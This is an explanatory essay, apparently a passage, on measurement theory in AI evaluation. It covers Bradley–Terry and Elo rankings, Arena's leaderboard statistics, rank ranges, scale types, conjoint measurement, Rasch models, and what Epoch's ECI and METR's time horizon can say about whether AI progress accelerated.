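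In published sample output from *Arena-Rank*, the software behind LMArena's leaderboards, the intervals for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Gemini 2.5 Flash just overlap. The difference between their scores is about 2.75 times its standard error if the errors are independent.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

When judges compare answers directly, each pair of systems has a win rate. Let P(x over y) be the probability that x wins, counting a tie as half a win for each. We can define x ⪰ y to mean that x wins at least half the time, or P(x over y) ≥ 1/2. This relation is complete. It is transitive if the probabilities satisfy *weak stochastic transitivity*:

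if P(x over y) ≥ 1/2 and P(y over z) ≥ 1/2, then P(x over z) ≥ 1/2.

A finite set of systems then has a faithful φ, which the evaluator can find by counting.

*Strong stochastic transitivity*, the stricter condition that Chawla and colleagues tested, also requires P(x over z) to be at least as large as both P(x over y) and P(y over z). If this condition holds and x beats y at least half the time, then x does at least as well as y against every other system, so win rates against any one baseline would never reverse the order of two systems. In Xu and colleagues' study of AI judges, different baselines produced different rankings, so either the strong condition failed there or the win rates were too noisy.

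### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model goes further and predicts the win rate of one pair from the win rates of others. It is easiest to state in terms of odds. Let O(x, y) = P(x over y)/P(y over x), so a win rate of 75% means odds of 3. The model assumes that odds multiply:

O(x, z) = O(x, y) × O(y, z).

To derive a score for each system, choose any reference system r and let w(x) = O(x, r). The product rule gives O(x, y) = O(x, r) × O(r, y) = w(x)/w(y), and therefore

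P(x over y) = w(x)/(w(x) + w(y)) = σ(θ(x) − θ(y)), where θ(x) = ln w(x).

Here σ is the same curve as in item response theory. The model is called additive because the logarithms of the odds add.

If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the predicted odds of A beating C are 3 × 3 = 9, which is a win rate of 90%. Any other win rate for A over C would violate at least one of the conditions.

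| Observed P(A over C) | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| 60% | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 80% | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 90% | Holds | Holds | Holds |

If A beats C in 80% of votes, the order A, B, C still holds, but the product rule fails because the odds are 4 instead of 9. With the same number of votes for each pair, the best-fitting model predicts 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 85% for A over C, each about 5 percentage points off. This failure is fairly easy to detect, since with 100 votes per pair the discrepancy in the log-odds is about two standard errors.

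The 80% doesn't rule out every additive model, because a curve other than σ could turn one step in θ into 75% and two steps into 80%. Whether equal steps in log-odds are equal amounts of capability is a separate question about scales.

The *Elo* system, which Arpad Elo developed for chess, uses the same curve. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 191 points. After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) note that scores updated this way adapt to change but never converge. Scores fitted to all the data at once do converge if true values exist, so fitting is the natural choice for AI systems whose specifications don't change.

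Rankings also depend on how many comparisons each system has. University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons, and that a newer model could otherwise look too strong. Elo rankings depended heavily on the user's settings. Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, tended to be the most consistent, especially when the numbers of comparisons were uneven.

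### Transitive but not additive

Even if there are no cycles, an additive model can put systems in the wrong order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, give a family of three-player examples. In one, player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 90% of the time. If every pair has played equally often, Elo scores fitted to all the results rank the players by average win rate, which is 55% for player 1 and 67.5% for player 2. Player 2 therefore gets the highest score, although player 1 wins more often than not against both of the others. Counting the players that each one beats at least half the time, and including the player itself in the count, gives scores of 3, 2 and 1, which preserve the order defined by "wins at least half the time".

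An evaluator may have good reason to prefer the average win rate, for example because player 2 does better against a random opponent. But the claim should then name the pool of opponents, because the pool affects the result. Adding near-copies of a system to the pool can change the averages. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time, so all three average 50%. If C's developer enters a copy of C, B's average rises to 58%, because B now has two opponents that it usually beats, while A's falls to 42%. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) finds that Elo's prediction error can grow very quickly as such copies are added.

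Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. When every v is positive,

P(x over y) = σ(v(x)v(y)(u(x) − u(y))).

A player with a larger v more reliably beats weaker players and loses to stronger ones. The model can reproduce the 75%, 75% and 80% exactly, with strengths of 0.69, 0 and −0.69 and consistencies of 1, 1.58 and 1. This exact fit is not evidence for the model, because the model has more adjustable numbers than win rates to fit. To test it, the researchers hid 20% of the pairs in a large collection of games and predicted their results. The model generally predicted better than Elo, with the largest improvements on games usually considered cyclic, such as Blotto and Kuhn poker. On Connect Four and a small version of Quoridor, extra parameters did not improve the predictions.

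The paper also analysed more than 4.7 million chess games between people on Lichess and 1.7 million StarCraft II games between people. For pairs of chess players with more than 80 games against each other, the model gave a fully transitive order. StarCraft II was less transitive than chess, even with more than 200 games per pair. The paper's title is therefore too strong, because some of the games it studied are not transitive. The paper does show that additivity needs its own test even where an order exists. None of these data are votes on AI answers, so we can't use them to settle whether the Bradley–Terry model suits a leaderboard of language models.

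### How Arena turns votes into scores

LMArena's site, formerly Chatbot Arena, is now called Arena. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it still fits a Bradley–Terry model to anonymous votes. The model can include other features of a comparison:

log-odds that x beats y = θ(x) − θ(y) + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + …

The z terms describe features of the comparison, such as differences in the style of the answers, and the β terms are their estimated effects. Removing the estimated effect of style gives the "style-controlled" scores.

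Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more corrections of this kind in May 2026. Arena had begun turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these comparisons, voters favoured the model on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model in the earlier chat. Arena added a feature for each bias when fitting its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

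Arena weights comparisons in inverse proportion to how often they appear, so that frequently sampled models don't dominate. This widens the confidence intervals. Since July 2025 it has calculated the intervals with a formula based on the central limit theorem instead of bootstrapping, which refits the scores to many resampled copies of the data. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, to join the leaderboard, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. The leaderboard scores are separate from Arena's AutoEvals, launched in July 2026. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, AutoEvals rank models using reward models, which are programs trained on people's preferences.

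Arena has checked some of the assumptions behind the scores more thoroughly than others.

| Assumption | Check or correction in Arena's changelog |
|---|---|
| The formula gives correct intervals | Close agreement with bootstrapping |
| Position and company do not affect votes | Both biases found in converted chats; features added |
| Votes are independent judgements of quality | Filters for repeated prompts, revealed identities and anomalous voters |
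| Win rates contain no cycles | None |
| Log-odds add | None |

The two kinds of interval agree, which is evidence that Arena calculates sampling error correctly. But both methods fit the same model. If that model is wrong, more votes will narrow the intervals, but the scores will still mispredict some pairs.

Arena also says that because of the reweighting, its scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities. Weighting all pairs equally does stop the scores from depending on how often each pair appears, but they still depend on which models are in the pool. In the example with win rates of 75%, 75% and 80%, votes on A–B and B–C alone would put A ahead of C by ln 9, or about 2.20, while votes on A–C alone would put A ahead by ln 4, or about 1.39. Apart from sampling error, each set of pairs would give the same answer only if the product rule held.

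Arena has published some of its votes, so outsiders could test the rule. For any three models A, B and C with many votes on every pair, they could add the log-odds that A beats B to the log-odds that B beats C, and compare the sum with the log-odds that A beats C. Leading models often have win rates close to 50% against each other, where departures from additivity are likely to be small, so the test would need to combine many triples.

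### Publishing ranges instead of one list

Arena now reports two kinds of rank. The *raw rank* is a model's position by score, with no ties. The *rank spread* runs from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow:

- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

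The spread improves on a single list, but two models' spreads can overlap even when the intervals put one model ahead of the other. Arena's advice to treat models with overlapping spreads as tied is therefore wrong in some cases. Suppose models X, Y and Z have the intervals 10–12, 9–11 and 8–9.9. Their spreads are 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3, so X and Z share rank 2. But X's whole interval lies above Z's, so X is ahead of Z in every order the intervals allow, and Z can be second only if X is first.

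An evaluator with few systems can avoid this problem by publishing every order that the data allow. In the invented data with 200 tasks per category, the intervals of A, B and C overlap, so all six orders of the three are possible, each with D last. If a comparison on shared tasks later established that A leads C but left the other two pairs open, three orders would remain: A, B, C, D; A, C, B, D; and B, A, C, D. The ranges of ranks would then be 1–2 for A, 1–3 for B, 2–3 for C and 4 for D.

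For long leaderboards, the number of possible orders grows too quickly to list them all, so ranges of ranks are more practical. But ranges can lose information. If the only established result among four systems is that K beats L, the ranges are 1–3 for K, 2–4 for L and 1–4 for the others. These ranges allow L to rank second and K third, even though K beats L. The evaluator should therefore publish the list of established pairwise results with the ranges.

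The ranges also need a stated confidence level for the whole leaderboard. If each of 20 intervals has a 5% chance of missing the true score, one will miss on average. Intervals at the 99.75% level would keep the chance of any miss below 5%, but the ranges would be wider. If the product rule is in doubt, the evaluator can also compute the ranges directly from pairwise win rates, without assuming that log-odds add.

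## What the numbers say beyond the order

The mean scores 63.3, 60.0, 56.7 and 33.3 and the counts 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent the same order of A, B, C and D. In the means, the gap between C and D is seven times the gap between B and C. In the counts, the two gaps are equal. A uniqueness theorem describes exactly how far two faithful sets of numbers can differ:

If φ is faithful to a weak order on S, then f(φ) is also faithful for every strictly increasing function f, and every other faithful function has this form.

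The first half holds because f(φ(x)) ≥ f(φ(y)) exactly when φ(x) ≥ φ(y). For the second half, suppose ψ is also faithful. Then φ(x) ≥ φ(y) exactly when ψ(x) ≥ ψ(y), since both are equivalent to x ⪰ y. Systems with the same value of φ therefore have the same value of ψ, so we can define f by f(φ(x)) = ψ(x). This f is strictly increasing because a system with a larger φ also has a larger ψ.

### Scale types and meaningful statements

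Stevens's three main types of scale differ in how freely one may change the numbers.

| Scale type | Permitted changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any strictly increasing f | Mohs hardness | Which of two values is larger |
| Interval | αφ + β, with α > 0 | Temperature in °C or °F | Ratios of differences |
| Ratio | αφ, with α > 0 | Length, time | Ratios of values |

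A statement is *meaningful*, in the technical sense, if no permitted change affects whether it is true. A meaningful statement can be false, like Ferrante and colleagues' example "a mouse weighs more than an elephant", which is false in both kilograms and pounds. "20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C" is not meaningful, because the same temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F. But it is meaningful to say that a temperature difference has doubled. If Rome was 5 °C warmer than Oslo last month and is 10 °C warmer today, the difference has also doubled in Fahrenheit, from 9 to 18 degrees.

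On an ordinal scale, which group has the higher average may depend on which numbers represent the order. Suppose developer A's two systems score 1 and 10, and developer B's score 4 and 5. A has the higher mean, 5.5 to 4.5. Replacing B's scores with 8 and 9 keeps all four systems in the same order, but B then has the higher mean, 8.5 to 5.5.

Every increasing transformation of the scores preserves the order of the two groups' means only if one group's scores stochastically dominate the other's, as in relation (6). Here neither group dominates, because 1 is below 4 but 10 is above 5.

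### The dispute about averaging search scores

Researchers who evaluate search engines disagree about how much this matters. Many of them use *reciprocal rank*, which gives a page of results a score of 1 if the first relevant result is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second, 1/3 if it is in third, and 0 if there is none. They average these scores over many queries. Norbert Fuhr objected that the score falls as much from first place to second as it does from second place to no relevant result. He concluded that reciprocal rank is only an ordinal scale, so nobody should average it.

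Moffat (2022) replied in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* that any values are acceptable if each has an external reason. Suppose a search company found that its users value a page at one cent if the first result is relevant, half a cent if they have to go to the second, and so on. The average reciprocal rank would then be the average value of a page in cents.

Moffat's other example is a university that pays professors $700, $750, $850 or $1,000 a week, depending on their rank. The ranks have no average, but eight professors can have an average salary of $812.50. Ferrante and colleagues answered that an interval scale needs equally spaced values, so one can't compute this mean. Moffat (2023) objects in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* that averaging the same eight salaries would presumably become legitimate if the university also allowed salaries of $800, $900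 and $950, even though nobody currently received them.

Moffat is right about the salaries. The requirement of equal spacing comes from *solvability*, the condition that one can always find objects that reproduce a smaller gap inside a larger one. Theorists use it to construct an interval scale from comparisons alone. Salaries in dollars don't have to be constructed from professors' ranks, because the university can add them up directly.

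Ferrante and colleagues are right that having a good reason for choosing some numbers does not make every statement about them meaningful. For reciprocal rank, somebody has to find out whether users value first place twice as much as second. We can't learn this from evenly spaced ranks either, and Ferrante and colleagues don't claim that such ranks measure usefulness better. They also report what seems the most practical suggestion, a neutral one by Robertson, which is to try several transformations and see whether the conclusion changes.

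The dispute goes back to a story that Frederic Lord published in 1953, in which a statistician averages the numbers on football shirts and remarks that the numbers don't remember where they came from. Scholten and Borsboom later showed that the averages in the story are evidence about the machine that assigned the numbers, not about the players. The same average can therefore support a conclusion about one attribute but not another. A system that scores 60% on a benchmark solves twice as many tasks as one that scores 30%, but it isn't necessarily twice as capable.

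### Observations that would fix the gaps

One way to get beyond the order is to compare gaps directly. Write Δ(x, y) for the step from y up to x. If judgements about which steps are larger satisfy certain conditions, including solvability, then there is a φ such that

Δ(x, y) is at least as large as Δ(z, w) if and only if φ(x) − φ(y) ≥ φ(z) − φ(w),

and φ is unique except for its zero and its unit. With few systems, such judgements only narrow the range of possible numbers. If we set C to 0 and A to 1, and the step from C to B is larger than the step from B to A, then B can be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. It is also unclear how to test which of two steps in capability is larger. Most people would probably agree that the step from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 was larger than the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but they may not agree about closer cases.

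*Additive conjoint measurement*, which Luce and the statistician John Tukey published in 1964, doesn't need judgements about gaps. It needs two factors that jointly affect an outcome, and an order of the outcomes. In AI evaluation, the factors could be systems and kinds of task, and the outcome could be the success rate. Write (x, t) ⪰ (y, u) if system x succeeds on tasks of kind t at least as often as system y succeeds on tasks of kind u. The aim is to find a capability φ for each system and an easiness ψ for each kind of task such that

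(x, t) ⪰ (y, u) if and only if φ(x) + ψ(t) ≥ φ(y) + ψ(u).

The size of a lead in capability is then the extra difficulty it can offset. The method was a reply to Campbell, who had served on a committee that concluded in 1940 that psychological attributes could not be quantities because nobody can lay them end to end like rods.

Such numbers can exist only if the data pass certain tests. One of these, *single cancellation*, requires the systems to have the same order on every kind of task, and the tasks to have the same order for every system. The invented data fail this test because A beats C at code but loses to it at mathematics. Data from a single category of task would be more likely to pass.

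*Double cancellation* is a stricter test. For any systems x, y, z and any kinds of task t, u, v:

if (x, u) ⪰ (y, t) and (y, v) ⪰ (z, u), then (x, v) ⪰ (z, t).

We can see why this is necessary by writing the two premises as φ(x) + ψ(u) ≥ φ(y) + ψ(t) and φ(y) + ψ(v) ≥ φ(z) + ψ(u). Adding them and cancelling φ(y) and ψ(u) from both sides leaves φ(x) + ψ(v) ≥ φ(z) + ψ(t).

These invented success rates on coding tasks pass:

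| System | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| 2 | 80% | 65% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 35% | 15% |

System 1 does better on medium tasks than system 2 does on easy ones (85 against 80), and system 2 does better on hard tasks than system 3 does on medium ones (40 against 35). System 1 must therefore do at least as well on hard tasks as system 3 does on easy ones, and it does (70 against 60). Capabilities of 12, 6 and 0 and easiness values of 9, 4 and 0 represent the whole table, because the nine sums of a capability and an easiness value are in the same order as the nine rates.

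Changing one cell is enough to make the table fail:

| System | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% | 55% |
| 2 | 80% | 65% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 35% | 15% |

Both premises still hold, but system 1 now does worse on hard tasks than system 3 does on easy ones (55% against 60%). No additive numbers can represent this table. Transforming the percentages without changing their order doesn't help, because the argument uses only the order. With real data, the evaluator would also have to rule out chance. If each rate came from 100 separate tasks, the difference between 55% and 60% would have a standard error of about 7 points.

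Passing the test in a small table doesn't determine the size of the gaps between systems. In the first table, the capability of system 1 could be 11.5 or 14 instead of 12, so we can't tell whether system 1 leads system 2 by more than system 2 leads system 3. More levels of difficulty would narrow the range. Luce and Tukey's theorem gives an interval scale, but it assumes solvability, which no finite table can establish directly.

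### The Rasch model and Michell's objection

The *Rasch model* is item response theory with the same slope for every question. The probability that system x succeeds on task t is σ(θ(x) − b(t)), where b(t) is the task's difficulty. Since σ is strictly increasing, the probabilities are in the same order as the sums of θ(x) and −b(t), so they pass every cancellation test if the model is exactly true. Psychometricians since Brogden (1977) have described the Rasch model as a probabilistic version of conjoint measurement.

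A table can pass the cancellation tests and still not fit the Rasch model. In the table that passes, system 1 leads system 2 by 1.56 in log-odds on easy tasks but by only 1.12 on medium ones, whereas the Rasch model requires the same lead on both.

Karabatsos (2001) and Kyngdon (2008) are among those who dispute that the two theories are so closely related. Conjoint measurement starts from an observable order, while the Rasch model describes unobserved probabilities, which researchers estimate from right and wrong answers by assuming the model holds. These estimates pass the cancellation tests automatically, even if the true probabilities would not.

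The model's gaps between abilities come from random errors. If systems made no such errors, each would solve every task below its ability and fail every task above it, and the results would show only an order. The psychologist Joel Michell calls this the Rasch paradox.

Michell's broader objection is that whether an attribute is a quantity is an empirical question. People can have a definite order of ability even if ability doesn't come in amounts that add up. In Michell's view, psychologists mostly assumed that the attributes they studied were quantities and built tests without checking for additive structure.

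A psychometrician can reply that nobody tests such a hypothesis in isolation. A Rasch model combines it with assumptions about errors and questions, and the data can contradict the combination. Statisticians have also developed tests of the cancellation conditions for noisy data. The reply is fair, because predicting answers to new questions is a test of the model. But successful predictions don't determine the size of the gaps, because the model makes the same predictions if we relabel every ability and difficulty with an increasing function and adjust the curve to match.

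### What an ECI point is

Epoch AI's index depends on the choice of curve in this way. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

success = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability (its ECI), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model is expected to score 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from benchmark scores, without using release dates or computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, it moved to the current Bayesian method in November 2026.

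The zero and the unit are conventions, chosen so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so it is meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI agrees in its FAQ that absolute values are meaningless by themselves, but it describes the scale as linear. In theory, according to the FAQ, the step from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as the step from 140 to 150.

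Additive conjoint measurement can't justify this claim, because the slopes differ. Epoch's page compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

WeirdML is easier than the other benchmark for a model at 140 but harder for a model at 150. The order of the tasks by difficulty therefore depends on the system, so single cancellation fails.

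The equal gaps come from the logistic curve, on which a rise from 50% to 73% on any benchmark is the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. We can change the gaps without changing any of the ECI's predictions. Let K = 2^(C/5) for each model, and define K for each benchmark from its difficulty in the same way. Under the formula, the odds of success are then the ratio of the two K values, raised to a power that depends on the benchmark's slope. The steps from 130 to 140 and from 140 to 150 are equal in C, but the later step is four times as large in K. Because C and K give identical predictions, no benchmark result can be evidence for one over the other.

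Epoch's FAQ says that other quantities need not be linear in ECI. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so K would have been roughly proportional to the horizon.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposed using the scale to detect rapid accelerations. Epoch AI has since reported that the best ECI score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, compared with about 8 before, which is about 90% faster. It also reported a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. It warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain.

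The 90% is a ratio of differences, so it doesn't depend on where Epoch puts the zero or on the size of a point. The claim is therefore meaningful if the ECI is an interval scale, but not if it is only ordinal. On an ordinal scale, we could shrink every point above the level of April 2024 to 8/15 of its size without changing the order of the models, and growth would then be a steady 8 points a year. On the K scale, progress was already accelerating before 2024, because steady growth in C is exponential growth in K.

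On the shrunken scale, a benchmark whose range spans the April 2024 level would need a curve with a kink instead of the logistic curve that Epoch uses for all benchmarks. Detailed data could in principle show whether the kink is real. The evidence for an acceleration on the ECI is therefore no stronger than the evidence that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checked the result on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit for each gave reasoning models a separate trend, about two to three times as steep as the trend for other models. WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused on training models for its unusual conditions, which allow five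 attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch also notes that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in trend would be hard to detect.

Epoch also cautions that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

### When a time horizon doubles

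METR's time horizon uses almost the same formula as the ECI, with human working time as the measure of difficulty. The probability that a system completes a task is σ(α(log h − log t)), where t is the time a skilled person needs and h is the system's horizon.

METR estimates a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference is 426 minutes, so if capability were proportional to minutes, this one upgrade would have added more capability than all earlier progress in AI. Measured in doublings, the increase is only 1.3, compared with 8.2 for the increase from one minute to 293.

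"The time horizon more than doubled" is meaningful because time is measured on a ratio scale, so whether the statement is true doesn't depend on using minutes or hours. It may still be wrong, since estimates for horizons this long have wide margins of error. "Capability more than doubled" also assumes that capability is proportional to the horizon, and METR's data don't support that assumption over the alternative that each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount of capability.

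Some evidence favors the alternative. The time people need seems to grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them, and a more able person tends to be faster by a constant factor. On tasks taken from METR's code, its own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired to be timed, but being ten times as fast on familiar code hardly means being ten times as able. The horizon is also roughly an exponential function of the plain share of METR's tasks that a model completes. It doubles with about every 6 percentage points added to that share, so a steady rise in the share appears as exponential growth in the horizon.

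### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

A sceptical essay from 2026 concludes that no existing measure is a good y-axis for AI capability, meaning a scale on which one extra unit always represents the same amount of improvement. According to the essay, the score must be linear in what the test measures, which must in turn be linear in capability. Sprint times easily meet the first condition but fail the second as a measure of footballing ability, because a footballer who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

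Bradley–Terry strengths fail at the second step in the same way, because they measure the odds of winning votes, not amounts of capability. They form a ratio scale for those odds, so doubling a system's strength doubles its odds against every opponent, provided the model holds.

The essay also suggests that the benchmarks may explain the acceleration of 2024. The first reasoning models arrived at about the same time as many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the tasks these models are good at. The newer benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. In the ECI formula, a rise in score from 25% to 75% corresponds to 22 points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.10, but only 15 points if the slope is 0.15. If the fitting method underestimates the slopes of the newer benchmarks, progress on them will look faster than it was.

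Something similar could affect METR's measure, which combines very short software tasks with much longer ones. Suppose a long task consists of ten steps that must all succeed. A model that completes 90% of single steps will finish 35% of such tasks, and a model that completes 95% will finish 60%. A small difference on short tasks becomes a large one on long tasks, so the trend could bend upwards when models move from short tasks to long ones. METR's acceleration begins at about that point. If this explanation is right, the accelerations in the two measures have a common source, so they don't confirm each other.

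The essay admits that this evidence is far from conclusive. The lack of acceleration on WeirdML fits the essay's explanation, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, but it also fits Epoch's. One reader proposed recalculating the ECI with other curves and scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. The essay's author expects the acceleration to persist with other curves and weaken only mildly on older benchmarks, but would not count either result as confirmation. That seems too strict, because if the acceleration also appeared on benchmarks older than the models, the arrival of new benchmarks could not be its cause.

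AI capability may eventually get a good y-axis. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, and physicists arrived at a proper temperature scale only by improving their instruments and theory together. No comparable theory of AI capability exists yet. According to the essay, economic measures are the least bad substitute, because the price buyers will pay for an upgrade at least shows what it is worth to them.

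Evaluators can also express progress as the time it takes to reach a stated result. Epoch's figures imply that a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI. The best models would take about 20 months to gain those points at 8 points a year, or about 10 months at 15 points a year. These forecasts are the same whether one writes capability as C or K, and evaluators can check them against later scores.
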